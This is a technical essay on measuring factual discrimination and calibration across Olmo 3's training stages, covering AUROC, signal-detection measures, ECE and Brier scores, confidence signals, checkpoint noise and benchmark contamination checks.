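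Finally, some public web pages were written by chatbots. The Common Crawl pages in Dolma 3 run from 2013 to the end of 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. The team kept the most recent version of near-duplicate pages, which tilts the mix slightly towards later years. The science-heavy crawl used in mid-training runs to June 2025. The Wikipedia data is less likely to contain chatbot text because its cutoff is March 2023.

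Ettinger and colleagues give these dates but don't estimate how much chatbot text the crawl contains. A researcher could make a rough estimate by counting stock chatbot phrases in pages crawled before and after November 2022. The earlier pages would show how often people use the same phrases. The count would miss any chatbot text that someone had edited, so it would be a lower limit.

When a model's training data is unpublished, researchers have no good way to find out what is in it. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods that use a model's outputs to judge whether a given text was in its training data. They used OLMo 2 because its data is published and they could check the answers. Given one text from the data and a similar one from outside it, the best methods picked out the training text 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. One of these methods scored only 59% on pretraining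 text. It scored 78% on mid-training text, mainly because the curated mathematics was easy to recognize. These methods are too weak to establish how much assistant text went into the base model of an open-weight release such as Qwen.

### The end of stage 1 as the "before alignment" point

The end of stage 1 is the best available "before alignment" point for Olmo 3. By then the model hasn't trained on Tülu 3 conversations, Flan, synthetic question sets or reasoning traces. The quality filter and any chatbot text from the web have still influenced it. Using an earlier checkpoint wouldn't remove these influences, because filtered web text makes up most of the stage from start to finish, and the model would also have learned less.

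Researchers often use the released base model as the starting point instead, which works if they only want to know what SFT, DPO and RLVR add. But this comparison can't show whether a model could tell true from false before it trained on any assistant-style data. The RL-Zero versions have the same limitation, because they start from the released base and Ai2 put reasoning traces into mid-training partly to prepare for them.

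Using the stage-1 checkpoint has a price, and the most obvious part is ability.

| Olmo 3 7B | End of stage 1 | Released base |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.3 | 66.9 |
| Multiple choice outside science | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Questions without options | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics | 23.5 | 54.4 |
| Code | 19.8 | 30.6 |

The loss is moderate for factual questions and severe for mathematics. Some of it may come from the question format, since a model can know a fact and still do badly on multiple-choice questions. A factual test on this checkpoint should therefore not require the model to follow a particular layout.

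The checkpoint is also unfinished, because the 7B model's learning rate was still at 10% of its peak at the end of stage 1. Mid-training then raised it to about 70% of the peak before lowering it to zero. A model usually improves when the learning rate comes down, whatever text it is trained on, so the gaps in the table reflect both the new data and the completed schedule. Calibration could shift for the same reason.

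Ettinger and colleagues tracked the 32B model during pretraining by averaging the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, because a single checkpoint's score depends so much on the learning rate. A researcher can partly correct for this dependence by averaging the last few checkpoints of stage 1 in the same way, which requires no additional training.

A better remedy is to continue training the stage-1 checkpoint on web text alone while lowering the learning rate to zero, as Ai2 does in the baseline runs for its microanneals. This would produce a finished base model with no deliberately added instruction data. The web text should come from Dolma 3 Mix to avoid adding a new source. At the speed Ai2 reports for mid-training the 7B model, 10 billion tokens would take about 330 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or under two days on a server with eight. I think this is worth doing for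 any study whose main claim is about what the model could do before alignment.

Another reason to prefer the 7B model for this work is that its mid-training checkpoint comes from a single run. For the 32B model, Ai2 averaged two mid-training runs and later averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-document stage, so weight averaging accounts for some of the difference between its stages.

A study should test at least three points along the lineage: the end of stage 1, the released base and the model after SFT. The change between the first two combines the effect of the instruction data with those of the mathematics, the code, the long documents and the falling learning rate. The change from the released base to the SFT model shows what SFT adds to a network that has already trained on much similar material. If that change is small, the reason may only be that mid-training had already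 produced part of the effect.

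## Measuring factual discrimination and calibration in a base model

Comparing the end of stage 1, the released base model and the SFT model requires a test that measures the same thing at all three points. This is hard because a base model that has learned a fact may still give the right answer a low probability if the prompt doesn't look like a document in which that answer would come next. If a score rises between two checkpoints, the model may have learned more facts or only become better at the test format.

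### Discrimination and the willingness to say "true"

Suppose we use a model to score a list of true and false statements, where a higher score means "more likely true". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so we don't have to choose a threshold.

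If the model gives verdicts instead of scores, we can count its hits H, the share of true statements it calls true, and its false alarms F, the share of false statements it calls true. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, turns these into two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the model places true and false statements. The criterion, c, measures the model's bias toward answering "true" or "false", and a positive value means a bias toward "false".

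| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Accuracy with equal numbers of true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.023 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 74% |

Model B separates true statements from false ones as well as model A does, but it has a higher threshold for answering "true", which lowers its accuracy by ten points. If A were a base model and B its aligned version, the drop in accuracy would look like lost knowledge, even though alignment had only raised that threshold.

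Two models can have similar accuracy but opposite biases. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test of when a model should call a software tool, on which gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples.

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the scores of true and false statements follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z, and a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. Language models don't seem to meet this assumption. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) asked three models trivia questions and tested how well the average log-probability per token of an answer separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones. With equal spreads, a plot of z(H)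 against z(F) has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.78 for the Llama 3 8B base model and 0.63 for its instruction-tuned version.

Because these slopes are below 1, part of any difference in d′ between a base model and its assistant may come from their different thresholds. If a model with the slope of 0.63 becomes more cautious, so that its false alarm rate falls from 16% to 2.3%, z(F) falls by 1 but z(H) falls by only 0.63. Its d′ then rises by 0.37, although it separates the items no better than before. With the base model's slope, the same change in false alarms raises d′ by 0.22.

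Cacioli fitted a version of d′ that allows for unequal spreads, but the fitted values can mislead too. Cacioli concludes that Mistral 7B Instruct discriminates better than Llama 3 8B Instruct because its fitted value is higher (1.97 versus 1.39). However, Llama has the higher AUROC (0.773 versus 0.713), and Cacioli warns that the method of grouping scores into bins inflated Mistral's fitted values.

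The same problem affects Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama models. The fitted sensitivities are close, 1.45 for the base model and 1.39 for the instruct model, and Cacioli takes this as a sign that instruction tuning mostly moves the criterion. But AUROC falls from 0.836 to 0.773, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. The study is also too small to settle the question. It used compressed models, and a hand check of the automatic grading found a 30.1% rate of right answers marked wrong, partly because the answers were wordy, which may have hurt the instruct model more. I'd use AUROC as the main measure of discrimination and c to describe the threshold.

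AUROC also has a weakness when the items are the model's own answers, because each checkpoint then has a different set of right and wrong answers. When Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0.1 to 2.0, the Llama base model's AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. AUROC rose because the higher temperature spread out the probabilities of the model's answers, not because the model was better informed. A fixed list of true and false statements keeps the items the same at every checkpoint. A study that uses the model's own answers has to keep the temperature constant and report accuracy alongside AUROC.

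### Calibration

Expected calibration error starts by sorting a model's answers into M bins by confidence. For each bin we take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

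Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, fifty with a confidence of 0.9 and fifty with a confidence of 0.5. It gets 45 of the first fifty right and 25 of the second. Accuracy equals confidence in each group, so ECE is 0.

To calculate AUROC, we compare each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74.

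Changing the confidences to 0.99 and 0.80 keeps their order the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But the model is now overconfident by 0.09 in the first group and 0.30 in the second, so ECE is 0.195. The last row of the table shows a model that gives the same 70 right answers but has a confidence of 0.7 in every answer.

| Confidences | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.170 |
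| 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.210 |

The third model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination because it is the sum of three parts. The first depends only on accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in all three rows. The second lowers the score when a model's groups of answers differ in accuracy, and subtracts 0.04 in the first two rows. The third is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and adds 0.049 in the second row only. Accuracy usually changes from one checkpoint to the next, so a Brier score can improve just because the model gets more questions right. It's a useful summary, but it can't replace separate measures of calibration and discrimination.

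Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a finite test, because chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ slightly from the average confidence. With 1,000 answers split equally into ten bins and an accuracy of about 70%, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is between 3 and 4 points. Comparing the ECE of two checkpoints therefore requires the same number of questions and the same bins for both.

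ECE also has no sign, so a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence can leave it unchanged. Average confidence minus accuracy shows the direction. Most studies compute ECE from the confidence in the chosen answer alone, while OpenAI's GPT-4 plot used the probabilities of all four options, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Where the confidence comes from

All of these measures need a number for each statement or answer, and there are at least six ways to get one.

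| Signal | Can a base model support it? | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer text | Yes, from early in training | Length, wording and how common the phrase is |
| Probability of the option letter | Once it can match letters to options | Skill with the format, preference for a letter |
| Probability of "True" against "False" | Usually, with examples in the prompt | Preference for one word |
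| Agreement among samples | Yes, with examples in the prompt | Temperature, and the method for deciding that two answers match |
| Stated confidence | Hardly | Numbers in the examples, learned habits of speech |
| Linear probe on activations | Yes | The probe's own training data |

To measure the probability of the answer text, we write a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is" and compare the log-probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney". This signal suits the stage-1 checkpoint best because it requires the fewest skills, and the model doesn't have to understand a question or follow a layout.

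When answers differ in length, the scoring rule can change which one ranks higher. Suppose a false answer is one token with a probability of 0.10, and the true answer is two tokens with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.70. The false answer ranks higher by total probability, because the true answer's total is 0.084. The true answer ranks higher by the geometric mean per token, which is 0.29 (the square root of 0.084). Neither rule is right in general, so it is safer to choose answers of similar length and check that the conclusion holds under both rules.

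The choice of false answers matters even more. Cacioli compared the log-probability of correct answers from the dataset's answer key with that of each model's own wrong answers. Log-probability barely separated the two in most conditions, with a sensitivity near zero, but it separated correct answers well from randomly chosen wrong ones, with sensitivities from 1.7 to 3.4. The first comparison is biased against the model, which produced those wrong answers because it assigned them high probability.

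A study of training stages could easily make the mistake of taking its false answers from the base model's errors. The base model would then look bad, and any later checkpoint would look like an improvement. The false answers should come from people or from a model outside the lineage, and should stay the same for every checkpoint.

For small models, Ai2 often uses a related measure, bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. It changes smoothly during training, but it doesn't measure discrimination, because a model that simply gets better at English will give higher probability to both the true and the false answer.

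#### Option letters

In the usual multiple-choice test, the prompt lists the options and we read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The model must work out the answer and then connect it to the right letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested the second step on its own with prompts that stated the answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Without the list of options, the finished models all produced the right colour every time.

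An older Ai2 model, OLMo 0724 7B, learned abruptly during pretraining to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. With three worked examples before each question, its accuracy was close to chance at 80,000 training steps and close to 100% at 100,000, though some of these checkpoints still did badly on harder tests. A researcher who plotted only a multiple-choice knowledge test across this period might see a jump and attribute it to new knowledge.

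The same experiment implies that ECE computed from letter probabilities will partly reflect how long a model has trained with letters. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranked the right letter first, but only by a small margin. As training continued, the margin grew until the right letter had most of the probability. The model's confidence therefore rose a great deal even though its accuracy was already high.

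OLMo 0724 is two generations old. The newer Olmo 3 7B reached 62.3 on MMLU by the end of stage 1, so it could evidently already match letters to options. After stage 1, however, Ai2 trained it on billions of tokens of multiple-choice questions. This may well have widened the margins between letters, which a researcher would see as a change in calibration. The colour task takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint as a check.

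On multiple-choice questions, base models tend to put most of the probability on something other than an answer letter, such as the start of an explanation. Suppose a model gives 0.07 to A, 0.01 to each of B, C and D, and 0.90 to all other tokens. Its raw confidence in A is 7%, but dividing by the total for the four letters makes it 70%. The raw number would make the model look very underconfident. Worked examples in the prompt reduce the problem, as He, Cui and colleagues (2023) found with Llama base models in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. Reporting the total probability of the four letters alongside the result shows how much the division changed the model's measured confidence.

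Some models tend to choose the same letter regardless of the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the right answer through all four positions and averaged the results, so a model that always chose the same letter would score exactly 25%. A smaller problem is that many tokenizers treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and reading the wrong one gives meaningless results.

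#### "True" and "False"

We can also show the model a statement, ask whether it is true, and score the statement as log p("True") − log p("False"). This measures something close to what we want to know, and it works on any statement.

If the model favours the word "False" regardless of the statement, every score falls by the same amount, which changes c and ECE but not AUROC. Dong and colleagues measure such a preference in their work on tool use, where "Yes" normally means acting. They also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. A preference for "No" makes the model look more reluctant to act under the normal wording and less reluctant under the reversed wording.

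The same approach works for facts. Suppose c is 0.9 when we ask whether statements are true and 0.1 when we ask whether they are false, after recoding the second set of answers so that "no" counts as calling the statement true. The model's threshold is the average, 0.5, and its preference for a negative answer is half the difference, 0.4. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models this way. Word preference explained most of the apparent reluctance to act in four of them, and the other twelve remained reluctant even after accounting for it. We need both wordings to tell whether alignment has made a model sceptical or only biased it towards the word "no".

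Reversing the question works only if the model can handle the reversed wording. If AUROC is much lower under that wording, the average of the two criteria is not very informative. With Olmo 3, the released base also has an advantage over the stage-1 checkpoint here, because it was trained on the true-or-false lists in the long-document data.

#### Agreement among samples

We sample many answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers name Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* used this kind of approach to measure calibration over meanings. The approach suits base models fairly well because a few examples are enough to get short answers, and different phrasings of the same answer are counted together.

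The share of sampled answers that match is a noisy estimate. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.065 with fifty. If a second language model judges which answers match, it may make more mistakes on an assistant's long answers than on a base model's short ones. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it consistently, so agreement will be high even though the answer is wrong. This is a calibration failure, and the measure should record it.

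#### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is works poorly even for assistants. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36 for stated confidence in OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models, well below chance. Reversing the scores would give 0.64 to 0.72, so stated confidence did contain information, but it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A general tendency to sound confident can't explain this, because it would raise all the scores without changing their order.

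The result is less general than it looks because half of the 200 questions were designed to have no right answer. They were about invented people, fake citations or future events. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model's fabricated answers sound more confident than its recalled facts, which is different from ranking right and wrong answers to ordinary questions.

Mason and Anand don't give the AUROC for each model. They describe all four as instruction-tuned, but the identifier they list for OLMo-3 lacks the "Instruct" found in the other three, so it isn't clear which version they tested. They also say the reversal appears in base models, but give no figures.

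A base model's stated confidence is close to meaningless. If the examples in the prompt follow "Confidence:" with a number, the model will too, but its number will depend largely on the numbers in those examples. Mason and Anand got much better results from the model's uncertainty about each next token, with an AUROC of 0.757 over the four models together. This uncertainty comes from the same token probabilities as the answer-text score and is available from any checkpoint.

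#### Probes

A linear probe classifies statements by a weighted sum of the network's activations. The model does not have to produce an answer, so its ability to follow a format matters much less.

Probes measure something different from the other signals. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers on statements with and without negation. The probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this information. A base model can therefore have a high probe score and a low answer score, and only the answer score describes what a user would see.

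A probe can also score well by learning vocabulary rather than truth if the true statements in a test use different words from the false ones. In another of Laubrock's tests, on whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes did well, but so did simple classifiers that used only word sequences. Wu and Wei's statement pairs differ only in the answer, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on vocabulary. Training the same kind of simple classifier on these statements shows how well wording alone still separates true from false.

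For most studies, it is probably best to measure discrimination using answer text on matched pairs and calibration using agreement among samples. Option letters are still worth including because much earlier work, including the GPT-4 plot, used them.

### Noise between checkpoints

Ai2 dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from the tests it used to develop Olmo 3 because models usually alternated between the more common answer and the less common one. If "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, a model that outputs only "yes" at one checkpoint and only "no" at the next will drop from 60% to 40% accuracy, even if what it has learned hasn't changed.

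This looks like a moving criterion. Dropping the test made sense for Ai2, which wanted a stable average accuracy, but a study of factual discrimination can keep yes-or-no questions and score them with AUROC, which doesn't change if only the threshold moves. If c varies widely among base checkpoints, a difference in c between one base checkpoint and one assistant is weak evidence that alignment changed the threshold.

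Other tests vary less. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. A 1-point gain from a new stage of training would still be too small to distinguish from this variation.

They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different random starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between late checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between these separate runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). This helps outsiders, who can rarely afford to repeat a pretraining run but can download thirty checkpoints.

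Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging results over several checkpoints and replacing accuracy with probability-based metrics. Both should help here, though they measured noise in benchmark scores, not in AUROC or ECE. A study should measure the noise in its own metrics at more than one stage of training, because the learning rate is much higher at the end of Olmo 3's stage 1 than at the end of mid-training.

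### A protocol for every stage

1. Fix the items before running any model. Use equal numbers of true and false statements in matched pairs, with false answers that don't come from any model in the lineage.

2. Give every checkpoint the same raw text, without chat markers. Then test the assistants again in their own chat format, and report this separately. If only the assistants get the chat format, the comparison mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of the prompt.

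3. Run each test with no examples and with about five, using the same examples at every stage and equal numbers of true and false ones. Repeat with two or three other sets of examples. A gap between stages that disappears once examples are present was probably a gap in format skill.

4. Use several wordings, including a reversed one, and move the right option through all positions. Report the range of results as well as the average.

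5. Keep the temperature at 1 throughout, and compute at least two of the signals for every checkpoint.

6. Report accuracy, AUROC, c, average confidence minus accuracy, ECE and the Brier score.

7. Use a bootstrap to get intervals. Draw a new set of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed and matched pairs kept together, and recompute every measure. Do this several thousand times. For a difference between two checkpoints, use the same draw for both and record the difference each time. Cacioli's AUROCs, from 5,000 questions, had intervals of about ±0.01, so 1,250 questions would give about ±0.02.

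8. Repeat the measurement on the last several checkpoints of a stage where the developer has released them. The bootstrap covers only the choice of questions, and a difference smaller than the variation between neighbouring checkpoints isn't evidence of an effect even if its bootstrap interval excludes zero.

Disagreements between the signals help to locate the change. If AUROC from option letters rises between the end of stage 1 and the released base while AUROC from the answer text stays level, mid-training has probably taught the model to take multiple-choice tests. If both rise by similar amounts, and the colour task was already near 100% at the end of stage 1, better factual discrimination is the more likely explanation, provided the test questions weren't in the mid-training data.

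## Checking whether the test questions were in the training data

If a test question was in the training data, the model may answer it from memory. This is hard to tell apart from good factual discrimination, because both produce correct, confident answers.

Suppose a model answers 60% of 100 new questions correctly, with a confidence of 0.6 in every answer. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Now replace 20 typical questions with leaked ones, which the model answers correctly with a confidence of 0.98. Accuracy rises to 68%, AUROC rises to 0.65 and ECE rises only to 0.004. The model seems to know more and to judge its own answers better, although it does no better on new questions.

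If a model's training corpus is published, outsiders can search it for the test questions. Otherwise, they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on them, which works poorly even with the best methods Shi and colleagues tested.

For factual questions, a leak is the test item itself appearing in the corpus, meaning the question with its answer in the same or similar words. Finding the fact alone is not a problem, because a model can only learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia from text that mentions it. How often the fact appears is part of what pretraining contributes. The wrong options can help identify a leak, since many pages name Canberra as the capital but few list it beside the same three wrong cities.

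### Searching for the exact words

Infini-gram is an index for finding phrases of any length in a very large corpus. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. A search of 6 trillion tokens takes about 43 steps.

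Shi and colleagues used infini-gram to confirm that texts were *not* in OLMo 2's training data. They split each text into all its runs of 13 consecutive tokens (13-grams) and calculated

η = (13-grams found anywhere in the corpus) / (all 13-grams in the text)

A text counted as unseen if η was below 20%. The accepted texts still shared 5.3% of their 13-grams with the corpus on average, so a few matches are normal. No candidate text from scientific preprints passed the filter, perhaps because preprints repeat so many stock phrases and formulas.

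This measure suits long documents better than test questions. A 20-token question has only eight 13-grams, so two chance matches give an η of 25%. A six-word statement has none. For short items, searching for the whole question and reading the text around each match is a better way to see whether the match comes from a test.

Ai2's OLMoTrace instead starts from a model's answer and looks for training text with similar wording, which is useful for investigating a single suspiciously confident answer. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) points out that such tools rely on shared words and don't use the model's internal state. A match shows that the text was available to learn from, but not that it caused the answer.

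### What Ai2 removed from Olmo 3's data

Ai2 wrote a tool called decon to clean Olmo 3's mid-training data. It samples n-grams at regular intervals from each document and compares them with the benchmark questions. When one matches, decon checks the neighbouring n-grams on both sides and removes the document if enough of them also match.

Much of the contamination came from Flan and the Nemotron question set, and some of it was complete validation or test sets pasted into templates. The first version of the tool missed the reading test SQuAD v2 because of a preprocessing error and handled another reading test, DROP, incorrectly. A search that finds nothing may therefore be broken. An easy way to check is to plant a few known questions in a copy of the data and see whether the search finds them.

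Ai2 then compared 100-billion-token mid-training runs on the cleaned and uncleaned data. Cleaning substantially lowered scores on DROP, SQuAD and the Minerva mathematics test, but it raised the score on GSM8K, even though GSM8K had leaked completely. Ai2, following the developers of Marin, attributes this to the leaked copies having a different format from the test. The size of a leak therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on scores. Cleaning also removed over 60,000 DROP training examples, so some of the drop in that score may reflect less training on that kind of question.

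Ai2 searched only for benchmarks in its own test suite. It also focused on mid-training and the long-document stage, because models seem to memorize most near the end of training. Anyone who uses a different test, or the checkpoint from the end of stage 1, needs to run a separate search.

Alignment data needs checking too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Ai2 had reported that the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% before the reinforcement learning stage to 32.9% after it. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the increase, which someone comparing the checkpoints would have credited to better reasoning. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

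### Searching for paraphrases

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, plus all the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data for the Instruct model. For two programming benchmarks, they selected up to 100 close matches per test item from each dataset. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to identify semantic duplicates, their term for matches that pose the same task as the test item or supply the idea needed to solve it.

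Researchers found at least one duplicate in the training data for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. When they reproduced Ai2's cleaning procedure, it removed only 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates and 5.8% of the CodeForces ones.

The MBPP figure is solid, since about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, but it is less alarming than it may seem because ordinary Python code can duplicate a test question by doing something common, such as flattening a nested list. The CodeForces figure depends more on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of non-duplicates, an item with 100 matches and no real duplicate would have a 63% chance of getting at least one false duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should reduce this problem. They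 regard their figures as lower bounds because the judge also missed some duplicates and they searched only a small part of the corpus.

They then measured how duplicates affect a model's scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on exact or reworded copies of half a benchmark, with worked solutions from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | Exact copies: seen half / unseen half | Reworded copies: seen half / unseen half |
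|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, so memorized answers can't explain the gain. The model probably learned how these mysteries work. It didn't improve on a second detective benchmark, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as a sign that the learning was narrow. But Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that benchmark, so the questions may be too hard to show improvement.

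In a further experiment with a more realistic level of contamination, the team trained the Olmo 3 7B base model on 10,000 SFT examples, 500 of which were reworded MuSR items, four for each of 125 mysteries. After five passes through the data, there was no clear difference from a clean run. After ten, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was 11.4 points higher than in the clean run, but over half of that gap came from the clean run getting worse. Four copies per 10,000 examples matches the rate the team estimated for a single MBPP item. But the training set included copies of all 125 mysteries, so murder mysteries made up 5% of it, which seems high for an accidental leak.

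These experiments covered code and reasoning, and none measured calibration. I expect less spillover between questions on a factual test, because learning one country's capital doesn't help a model name another's. Practice with the multiple-choice format could still raise scores that depend on option letters.

### The Soofi S leak

The Soofi S base model was accidentally trained on paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Droste and colleagues disclosed that the questions were in QA-base, a dataset used in the second training stage and meant to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks in English and German. GPQA has no training set, but its test questions are labeled "train" by default, so the program that selected data by that label included them.

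The team tracked benchmark scores throughout this stage. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions were added to the training data. The 11.1-point gain looked ordinary because, over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a Python test, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. People outside the team found the problem shortly after release by reading the published dataset.

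An audit then found that the same mistake had let three more benchmarks into the training data, including TruthfulQA. Soofi S's score on TruthfulQA is therefore not good evidence of how well it resists common falsehoods. Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and released a corrected dataset, but this doesn't change a model already trained on the old one.

For future runs, the team checks each dataset against a list of approved training splits and screens the final mix for n-gram overlap. The list would have prevented this leak, but the n-gram screen might well have missed it, because such filters removed few semantic duplicates in tests by Spiesberger and colleagues.

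### What later training does to a leak

Leaked test questions can also affect the aligned model even when they have no visible effect on the base model. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models on 25 billion tokens. In one version of each run, they inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped when the questions appeared in training, but by the end of the run they were about level with the clean models' scores.

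Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same clean SFT or the same clean reinforcement learning. The contaminated models pulled ahead again, by more than 2 points in almost every case and by as much as 4.

After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into more general skill. The GSMPlus result is weak support for this because its questions are edited versions of GSM8K's, so HumanEval is a better test.

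This is a serious problem for separating the effects of pretraining from those of alignment. If the same is true of factual questions, a leak in the pretraining data could leave the base model's score unchanged and raise the SFT model's score by a few points. We would then credit SFT with an improvement that depended on the leak. Removing leaked items only when the base model does suspiciously well on them would not help.

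The size of the effect is uncertain. The error bars don't include chance variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps of 2 to 4 points. The SFT and reinforcement learning used training questions from the leaked benchmarks. General assistant data may bring back less of what the model memorized because it resembles the leaked questions less.

### Tracing stated confidence to the training data

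Xia and colleagues used the published training data to study where a model's stated confidence comes from. They had OLMo assistants answer questions from five factual benchmarks and then give the probability that each answer was correct. For each answer, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They did this separately for pretraining and post-training data.

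They then estimated each example's influence by comparing gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change a model's parameters to make a text more or less probable. The influence of a training example d is

ψ(d) = cos( ∇ℓ(d), ∇ℓ(q, a, p, c) )

where ℓ is the model's loss on a text, q the question, a the answer, p the request for a probability and c the stated confidence. A high value means that training on d would also tend to make the second text more probable. To save computation, Xia and colleagues took gradients only for the input embeddings, the parameters that represent each token as it enters the network.

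With ten examples of each kind, every question gives 100 comparisons. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons in which the example about the question has more influence, divided by the number in which the example about confidence does.

| Model (Instruct version) | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Both | Comparisons won by examples about the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
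| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo 2 13B may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. I think the evidence is thin, because their search of pretraining data used an existing index of Dolma 1.7, an older Ai2 corpus. Shi and colleagues list a different web collection, DCLM-Baseline, as OLMo 2's web text. The post-training figures are more reliable for the OLMo 2 models because Xia and colleagues indexed the actual post-training data.

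Leaving the stated confidence out of the calculation also barely changes the ratios, which go from 0.78 to 0.75 for the 13B model and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo 2 7B. Xia and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is robust. It could equally mean that the method mostly measures influence on the question, the answer and the request, and measures little of the influence on the confidence itself.

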